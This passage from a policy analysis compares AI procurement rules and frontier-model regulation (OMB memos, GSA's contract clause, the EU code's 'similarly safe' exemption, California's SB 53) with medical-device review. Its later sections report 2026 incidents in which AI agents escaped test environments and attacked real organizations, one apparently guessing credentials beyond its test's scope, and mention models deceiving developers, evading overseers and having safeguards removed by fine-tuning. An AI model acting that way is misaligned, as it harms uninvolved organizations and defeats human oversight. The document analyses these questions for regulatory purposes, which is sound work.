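Under the texts, duties still appear to apply when an agency uses an exempt product for a high-impact decision. The exclusion is part of the definition of an "AI system", but OMB defines high-impact AI by its output, without using that term, and applies the use memo to any "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI". Because the seven practices don't depend on the definition of an AI system, an agency would have a weak argument if it cited the use memo's copy of that definition, exclusion included, as a sign that Congress wanted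 ordinary office products left alone.

The agency can therefore have these duties without the contract rights that would help it meet them. For instance, it must monitor the AI for changes, but the contract may not require the vendor to announce them.

### An assistant that starts sorting benefit claims

Suppose a benefits agency buys a popular office suite. Midway through the contract, the vendor adds an assistant that can read a folder of documents and answer questions about them. Claims officers with a backlog start using it to sort applications into "likely eligible", "needs more evidence" and "likely ineligible", which gives the agency a claims-sorting system it never decided to buy.

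| Stage | Duty | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Testing and AI contract terms under the purchasing memo | Probably not for the suite, but probably yes for an assistant that the agency buys separately |
| Before deployment | Security authorization and privacy rules | Yes, with or without AI |
| Drafting routine emails | The seven practices | No |
| Sorting claims | The seven practices | Yes, once the output is a principal basis for decisions |

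The last row depends on how officers use the piles. If the assistant only separates disability claims from survivors' claims, and an officer still reads each one as carefully as before, its output is probably not a principal basis for any decision. If officers give claims in the "likely ineligible" pile a five-minute look before denying them, the output almost certainly is a principal basis for those denials, even if an officer signs every one.

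The practices could make a real difference here. Suppose the assistant sorts 10,000 claims, of which 8,000 are valid, and wrongly puts 5% of the valid ones, or 400 claims, in the "likely ineligible" pile. If the officers catch three-quarters of these mistakes, 100 people still lose money they were entitled to. A test on 500 valid claims from past years would have revealed about 25 such errors before the assistant was used on live cases.

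The duties are easy to miss because a change in how staff use the software triggers them. Nobody signs a contract or files a form, so the chief AI officer may not know there is anything to assess. Agencies must list their uses of AI at least once a year, but the list will omit any use that managers haven't noticed. In medicine, a product's category depends largely on its maker's claims, whereas here the vendor may have accurately described its product as office software before the agency's staff used it for something else.

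### How agencies bought frontier models

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. In August 2025 it added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of commercial products with terms already agreed, so agencies could order them without starting a competition from scratch.

AI companies offered their products to agencies for almost nothing under GSA's OneGov program, which negotiates discounts for the whole government. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, Anthropic offered Claude for $1, Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents for 18 months. Microsoft gave its AI assistant, Copilot, free for up to a year to agencies that already had its most expensive office license. Microsoft's offer makes the benefits example fairly realistic.

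The program has since spread to smaller sellers. Konkel (2026) reports in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that a Maryland firm agreed to discount its software licenses and pilots until September 30, 2028.

A chatbot is a product whose main purpose is AI, so the exclusion for embedded AI does not cover it. OMB's purchasing memo also sets no minimum price below which its rules don't apply. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made their offers before September 30, 2025, when the memo's requirements began to apply to new solicitations. Agencies could therefore start using these models before they had to follow the memo's rules.

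The low prices also weaken the usual argument for trusting the market, because an agency can't judge from a $1 price what the product is worth or what it will cost later. Switching is expensive once thousands of employees rely on one assistant, and OMB had warned agencies about this kind of dependence in the purchasing memo.

The models still needed security authorization. An agency official must authorize an information system before the agency starts using it, and for cloud services the official can often reuse an assessment from FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud products. Anthropic's offer included a version of Claude that met FedRAMP's "High" standard, for sensitive unclassified data. When OpenAI announced its offer, it cited an authorization that GSA itself had issued for ChatGPT Enterprise. FedRAMP also gave AI assistants priority in its queue.

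This review assesses whether outsiders could steal or alter the government's data. It covers matters such as encryption, access controls and the handling of security incidents. An assistant could pass the review and still sort valid claims into the wrong category.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA later wrote a contract clause for AI, and the final version treats ordinary office software completely differently from the drafts.

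GSA released the first draft of its AI contract clause in March 2026. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) connects the draft to the government's public break with Anthropic. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not agree to its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. The March draft would have licensed the government to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", but GSA dropped that provision in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

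Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) observes that GSA had been moving its terms closer to those of commercial software for about a decade. The draft clause moved them further away, but it used the statutory definition of an AI system, including the exclusion for common commercial products.

GSA opened a second draft to public comment on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). According to PilieroMazza (2026), the draft applied only to LLMs that process government data, and it exempted AI in products such as word processors and AI that was incidental to a purchase. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the limits of these exemptions as unclear. The contractors' coalition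 called the exemption for commercial products too narrow, and BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to expand it.

GSA's final clause, by contrast, expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). It applies only if the LLM is a "material feature" of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). It does not apply if the government doesn't use the LLM. The clause would therefore cover the assistant in the benefits example if the agency bought the suite through a GSA contract containing the clause, even though the same suite may be exempt from OMB's purchasing memo.

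The clause requires contractors to tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate. This helps when a supplier alters a model, a problem medical device makers also face. The government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend use of the model at any time. The clause prevails over the vendor's ordinary terms of service where the two conflict.

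The clause is still mainly about data. Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to train their models to answer accurately, but the clause sets no minimum accuracy for any task. The government may test the model but is not required to. Vendors also make the first judgment about whether a change is material, much as device makers decide whether a software change needs a new 510(k).

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also criticized the June draft for possibly shutting out open-source AI and for its "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). GSA largely removed the phrase and relaxed some rules for fully open models. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that commenters were partly relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

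GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulation before completing a formal rulemaking. The clause appears in an updated version of *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a memo first issued in January to carry out the president's order on simplifying purchases. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6. Contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing contracts.

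### Targeting software and autonomous weapons

OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes attacks that could seriously injure people. But neither memo covers national security systems, which include software for commanding forces or directly carrying out military missions. For those systems, OMB refers readers to other policies, including the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

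The directive, which the Pentagon last substantially revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks.

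A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if software finds, tracks and ranks the possible targets. Software that only advises a human is even further from what the directive mainly covers, because it may not be part of a weapon at all. The laws of war and the military's ordinary targeting rules still apply to the people who use it.

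Maven is the best-known software of this kind. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The current system, from the software company Palantir, combines many sources of intelligence and helps officers identify and choose targets. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

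AI's role in that strike is disputed. US officials quoted in press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

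A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long officers spent on each target, because many teams work at once and planners prepare target lists long before a war. Still, the pace makes it reasonable to ask how closely anyone checked. If the school was listed because of an old photograph, an officer with only a few minutes might have approved it with or without AI.

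The directive's senior review would not have applied as long as a person selected the targets, whatever the investigation finds. The Pentagon deliberately based the requirement on whether a human makes that decision, and there is no sign that it or Palantir disguised an autonomous weapon as advisory software. But the human decision may not provide much protection when software suggests targets faster than people can examine them. The FDA won't accept urgent clinical software as mere decision support for the same reason.

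### The case for fast buying, and what auditors have found

Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed a "widening gap" in the government's adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025). Speed matters more for AI than for most purchases because if an agency takes 18 months to choose a model, its staff may receive one that is several generations old. In the meantime, some of them will use free chatbots on their own, without the data protection that a government contract provides.

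Custom software also has a poor record. The FBI abandoned its Virtual Case File system in 2005 after spending more than $100 million on it. In 2016 Palantir won a lawsuit against the Army under the 1994 law that favors commercial products. The Army had planned to pay for the development of a new intelligence system without properly considering whether a commercial product would meet its needs.

But calling a product commercial does not give it the benefits of a real market. In the 1990s the Air Force began buying the C-130J, a military transport plane, under commercial rules. The Pentagon's inspector general, in *Contracting for and Performance of the C-130J Aircraft* (2004), found this unjustified. The Air Force had conditionally accepted 50 planes at a cost of $2.6 billion, though none met the contract's specifications. It moved to a traditional contract in 2006. Few private customers were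 flying the plane, so there were few earlier buyers to find its faults.

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is much closer to a true commercial product than a military plane like the C-130J is. The C-130J is a better comparison for a specialized targeting system, or for a general model that an agency has adapted to a task only governments perform.

Audits of AI purchases have so far covered how much agencies buy more than how well the products work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that 11 agencies had 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. In a January 2026 report on AI acquisitions, GAO found that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration were not systematically collecting lessons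 from their AI purchases. Without such records, an agency that buys a claims assistant has little way of learning how often another agency's assistant was wrong.

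## Equivalence claims in the rules for frontier models

The chatbots that federal agencies buy did not need a regulator's approval before release. Neither US nor EU law requires such approval for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers test their own models, and recent laws require them to publish or report some of the results. A developer's obligations depend on whether the law covers its model, whether the model counts as new, and whether the company has released it. The developer usually makes the first judgment on each question, as a device maker does when it picks a product code.

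### Which developers the laws cover

Lawmakers mostly identify frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Some also consider the developer's revenue.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 10^25 operations | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | $500 million a year for the heaviest duties |
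| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | 10^26 operations | $500 million a year |

The EU also has a lower tier, for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document it and respect copyright. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also assess and reduce dangers such as large cyberattacks or loss of control. The provider of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore has the strictest duties in Europe but none under California's law.

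Compute is a convenient measure because a company knows it before training ends, but it tracks capability only roughly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. The EU threshold of 10^25 operations also catches more models each year. The experts who led drafting of the EU's safety code assumed the code would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, in a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code.

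A developer can't easily get under a compute threshold by splitting up the training. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, and the EU Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 differ in who checks a claim that a model isn't covered. In the EU, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the training-compute threshold or learning that it will. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides, and it can also designate a model below the threshold. Under SB 53, no official has to confirm the developer's own count of its training compute. Companies rarely publish this figure, so outsiders can only estimate it.

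According to the National Law Review, SB 53 reserves its most demanding duties for developers whose revenue, with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but no sales could therefore train the world's most powerful model and face only the lighter duties, which include a short public report. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this easier treatment among the changes that narrowed the bill. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the state's technology department must review the definitions every year.

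### The EU code's "similarly safe or safer" models

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a provision that closely resembles a 510(k). A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one and skip some of the code's requirements.

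The developer makes the claim separately for each risk. Every signatory to the code must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A new model could pose a similar weapons risk to the old one but a greater risk of cyberattacks.

The developer first needs a "safe reference model", which corresponds to the predicate in a 510(k). This model must either have gone through the code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out on July 10, 2025. The developer must know the model well, including its design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

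The developer then has to establish three things about the new model:

- It cannot reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on "light-weight benchmarks" of general ability and of skills relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that doesn't materially increase the risk.
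- It knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

It also has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the claim in its report to the AI Office.

If the claim holds, the developer doesn't need to have independent evaluators test the model for that risk before release, or to give outside researchers free access to it afterward. It also doesn't need to publish a summary of its report. If the claim holds for every risk, the developer can skip the updated report it would otherwise have to produce every six months for its most capable models. It still has to assess the risks itself, send the AI Office a report and disclose serious incidents.

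| | 510(k) | "Similarly safe or safer" |
|---|---|---|
| Whose product can serve for comparison | Any company's | Almost always the developer's own |
| Older products accepted without full review | Devices on sale before May 28, 1976 | Models on the market before July 10, 2025 |
| Evidence | A description first, then test data if needed | Benchmark scores in every case |
| Who decides | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which reports its reasons |
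| What the developer avoids | De Novo review or premarket approval | Outside testing, some updates and publication |
| If the older product proves unsafe | Existing clearances remain | The developer has six months to find another reference or do the skipped work |

The code's test is better than the 510(k) in some ways. Kim's main complaint about the FDA is that a description of a trained model reveals little about what it does, whereas the code requires measurements. A developer would also struggle to use a rival's model as its reference, because it would need access to that model's parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and everything else required for a full assessment. This rules out most chains like the one from Sectra's image viewer to WRDensity.

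The exemption for older models should also matter less than its medical counterpart. In July 2025 the most advanced models on the EU market included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. A developer whose model beats these on benchmarks can't claim that it is similar to them, so the exemption mainly helps developers of smaller and cheaper models.

Chains of comparisons within one company are still possible. A model that qualifies as similarly safe can itself become a reference once its developer completes the assessment and the AI Office has its report. Suppose outside evaluators test model A, and the company then compares B with A, C with B and D with C. The code does not require a comparison of D with A, so minor gains in capability could add up, as small losses of accuracy can in a chain of 510(k)s.

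Light-weight benchmarks can also miss real gains. With 200 questions and a score of 90%, the margin of error is about 4 points. If both models answer nearly every question correctly, the test can't distinguish them, although one may be much better at working alone for several days. The developer would have to identify that difference when it considers how the new model could cause harm.

The biggest weakness is that the developer's own staff decide whether the model is similar enough to another model to skip outside evaluation. They still evaluate the model themselves, but if they underestimate it, the exemption has removed the outside evaluators, who are the most likely to notice. The AI Office can question the claim after reading the developer's report, but the code doesn't require the report until the model goes on sale, and the developer can sometimes send the full version up to 15 business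 days later.

The code's commitment on cybersecurity also relies on a comparison between models. It doesn't require a developer to protect a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one model, from any developer, whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is sensible, since a thief would gain little. But as better downloadable models appear, more closed models become exempt, even if they have dangerous skills in one area that the open model lacks.

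### Changes to an existing model

Many companies build on a model that someone else trained. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if its modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model. Those duties cover only the modification.

Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations. The threshold for a modifier is

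(6 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 2 × 10^25

A company that trains the model further with 1.5 × 10^25 operations stays below the threshold for further training. If it had used the same compute to train a model from scratch, the EU would have presumed that the new model posed systemic risk.

The result changes if the company doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original model took. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the threshold for a model with systemic risk is then one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The same modification would use more than four times that much compute, so the company would have good reason to find a credible estimate.

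Several modifications can also add up. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they received, the total reaches about 2.2 times the original compute (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), but no company has crossed the one-third threshold. The Commission treats that threshold as an indication, so it could depart from it in a case like this.

The Commission chose a high threshold so that ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't turn thousands of small companies into regulated providers. That is reasonable for a company that adapts a model to legal documents, but some dangerous changes are so cheap that compute is a poor measure of them. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 10 examples, for less than $0.20.

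The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the developer's later changes belong to the same model's life cycle and never create a new model. The developer's duties continue through those changes. Under the code, a developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier case for safety must repeat the full risk assessment and update its report before releasing the change. A developer gains nothing by calling a major upgrade version 5.1 instead of version 6, unless it also claims that the upgrade barely affects the risks.

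California sets its threshold in words rather than as a fraction. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the statute, which requires a public transparency report for a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute does not define "substantially". Retraining that doubles a model's success at writing computer exploits surely qualifies and correcting its spelling doesn't, but a developer and its critics might reasonably disagree about longer memory, access to a web browser or a weaker filter on biology questions. The FDA, by contrast, gives device makers a list of questions for deciding whether a software change needs a new 510(k).

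### When companies test again

The leading developers had their own rules for new testing before these laws existed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all began with numerical thresholds based on "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

| Company | Trigger in the first version | Trigger in a later version |
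|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months (2023) | A release significantly more capable than the models in its latest risk report, with a new report every three to six months (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective compute (2023) | Every frontier model it releases, and updates or smaller copies with unexpectedly large gains (April 2025) |
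| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | The first outside release of a frontier model, then later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance (September 2025) |

All three replaced a number with a judgment. There were good reasons for this, since nobody agrees on how to measure effective compute, and a model can gain dangerous skills from a little extra training or a new tool. However, an outsider could have disputed whether a company had reached a fourfold increase, but can hardly prove that a model is "significantly" more capable before anyone has tested it. Anthropic's regular reports reduce this problem because one is due even if the company thinks nothing important has changed.

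These policies now have some legal force. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A company that ignores its own trigger for testing can therefore break state law. But the company can change the trigger if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

### Two disputed releases by OpenAI

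On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, the report in which it usually describes a model's risks and test results. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no separate card because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, later added that the model introduced no new ways of interacting and was not more intelligent than o3, which had a card.

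Critics replied that the public still needed the information. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that system cards, though voluntary, are the industry's main tool for transparency about safety tests. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the White House that it would report on all significant new releases of models more powerful overall than the current frontier. OpenAI could say that GPT-4.1 fell outside that promise, but the critics could answer that it was far better than GPT-4, one of the promise's examples of the frontier.

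Whether GPT-4.1 was more capable than earlier models depends on which one it is compared with. It was less capable than o3 but clearly better at programming than GPT-4o, the model it was meant to improve on. Models can also differ in their tendencies and safeguards, which a comparison of intelligence leaves out. Within days of the release, the researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after both were fine-tuned on insecure code. The security company SplxAI found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. These findings came from particular tests rather than a full assessment.

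Under the EU code, OpenAI could now make much the same argument by claiming that such a model was similarly safe to o3. It might still avoid publishing anything, but it would have to compare the models' tendencies and safeguards as well as their capabilities, and give the AI Office its reasons. Under California's SB 53, a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier model and needs a report, even if it is less capable than an older one. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute, so it is unclear whether the law would have applied to it.

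The second dispute came after SB 53 took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had broken the law. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misaligned behavior, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and said OpenAI had released the model without them.

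OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and that indirect tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It told Fortune it was confident it complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported the law, did not find the framework ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

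The dispute was about whether a requirement in OpenAI's own policy covered the model. OpenAI did not hide the model or claim that it was an old one. If the company's reading is right, the safeguards depended on an ability that OpenAI could measure only indirectly, using tests it judged itself. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI could have avoided a breach by amending one sentence before the release. SB 53 is much more effective for enforcing clear promises than for getting companies to write them.

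### Models in use before release

Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it to customers. During that time the model may write the company's code or help train its successor.

SB 53 partly covers models that a developer uses internally before release. Its transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available for outsiders to use. But according to Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer's framework must address how the company assesses risks before it uses a model extensively internally, and how it manages catastrophic risks from that use. Wilson Sonsini notes that these include the risk of a model getting around its overseers. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, according to Morrison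 Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). State officials therefore learn something about unreleased models, but only from the developer's summary, and the public gets nothing until release.

The EU Act is less clear about whether it covers internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, finds four ways to read the Act as covering it and several objections to them. The Act applies to an AI system, such as a finished chatbot, when a company puts it into service, including for its own use. For a general-purpose model, the relevant clause mentions only placing it on the market. Apollo Research acknowledges in a summary that a company could use this difference to argue that the Act does not cover a model it keeps to itself.

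The Act's recitals, which explain its articles but aren't binding, support both sides. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* contains an exception for models used only in internal processes that aren't essential to providing others with a product or service and don't affect people's rights. But its next sentence says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to their duties. The recital is clear that a developer that sells a chatbot can't claim that it hasn't released the model inside it.

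A company can also dispute what counts as a release. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public, soon including users of its free app, but published no model card for several weeks. Google told TechCrunch that this was an "experimental" release to gather feedback and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting those commitments. Gradual releases can be a real precaution, but a trial open to anyone with an account exposes the public to much the same risks as an ordinary launch. Under California's definition, the trial would have counted as a release unless the main purpose of giving outsiders access was to develop or evaluate the model.

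### Whether the research exemption covers the 2026 hacks

In the summer of 2026, tests of several companies' AI agents affected organizations that were not involved in the tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope.

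The AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the central legal problem of whether the Act covers models that escape while their developers are testing them.

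Outside lawyers argue that the EU AI Act doesn't cover models that haven't reached the market. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25* shows that lawmakers meant to include product-oriented research, so the exemption isn't limited to pure science. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing things on the market and putting them into service. There may therefore be no product to regulate until a model reaches the market.

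The Commission says the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle", starting with the large pre-training run. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. An agent that escapes a closed test and hacks a real company has acted in the real world, but its escape is not obviously a trial of this kind.

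The Commission's case looks strongest if the tested model was a version of one already on sale, because the developer had continuing duties and the Commission considers later versions part of the same model. The case is also reasonable if the developer released the model afterward, because the risk assessment for that release should have covered what happened in testing. It is weakest for a model the company never sells. The exemption's wording fits that model well, even though the model could do as much damage in a test as any other.

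Enforcement would also be awkward. The AI Office can restrict the sale of a model, or withdraw or recall it, but these measures don't affect a model that isn't on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut the model down and was using a different one. The Commission could still fine the provider up to 3% of its yearly sales if it established a breach.

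Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission said it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's request for comment.

In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required. If a report was due, the Act must apply to at least some tests. Under the code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

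California might not require a report on a similar incident. While drafting SB 53, legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but not if it does so in a test designed to elicit that behavior. An agent that hacks a company without hurting anyone could fall outside both provisions.

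### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document sets out four layers of checks, including some by outside evaluators and an independent board. The companies also agreed to internal controls and internal audits, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

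Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It commits only the six companies that signed, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

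Companies can avoid most of the checks in the EU code by saying that a model is similar to an old one or still in research. These arguments wouldn't work against outside evaluators who can see unreleased models. But if a company can choose which models the evaluators see, it could use the same arguments to withhold some of them.

Federal standards could also affect state law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the Office of Emergency Services may accept federal laws, regulations or guidance documents in place of SB 53's requirements if they are "substantially similar" or stricter. The provision covers safety incident reporting, and a one-page promise of audits would hardly qualify. A detailed federal reporting standard might, but California officials would have to decide whether it was similar enough.

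## Lessons for the review of frontier models

Since at least 2017, lawyers, researchers and some AI companies have proposed that powerful AI should need a regulator's approval before release, as drugs and the riskiest medical devices do. Frontier models differ from devices in ways that make such a review harder and, in some respects, more valuable.

### How far the comparison with devices holds

Reviewers use a medical device's intended use to decide what to test. NeuroCareAI needed only mammograms to test MammoSightAI, because the program only sorts them. People use a frontier model to write software, plan chemistry experiments and draft speeches, so no set of test cases covers everything it will do. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that the FDA's methods fit finished applications better than foundation models, because identifying all of a foundation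 model's possible harms in advance may be impossible. The institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, thinks financial regulators' treatment of systemic risk may be a better guide.

That is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe in general, but a weaker one against testing it for particular dangers. An evaluator can measure how often a model breaks into a practice network without knowing what else people will use it for. The EU code's four required risks therefore give evaluators some of the guidance on what to test that intended use gives them for a device.

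Harm from a model can also reach people who never chose to use it. If a mammogram program misses cancers, the hospital that bought it must answer to patients and lawyers, but the victim of a cyberattack may have no connection to the model that helped plan it. AI Now points out that doctors and insurers provide a second check in medicine, since they can refuse to recommend or pay for a product they doubt. A company can't refuse the model used to attack its network, so review before release is more important for a frontier model than for most devices.

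The FDA also has decades of staff experience and data, but it started without them. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, recounts how in 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a drug for strep throat after checking its flavor, appearance and smell. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous, and it killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a new drug could go on sale.

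One speaker in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* argues that the FDA learned much of what it knows by reviewing companies' evidence. If so, an AI regulator has to start reviewing models before it is skilled at it, and its early decisions would probably be poor.

### Proposals for approval before release

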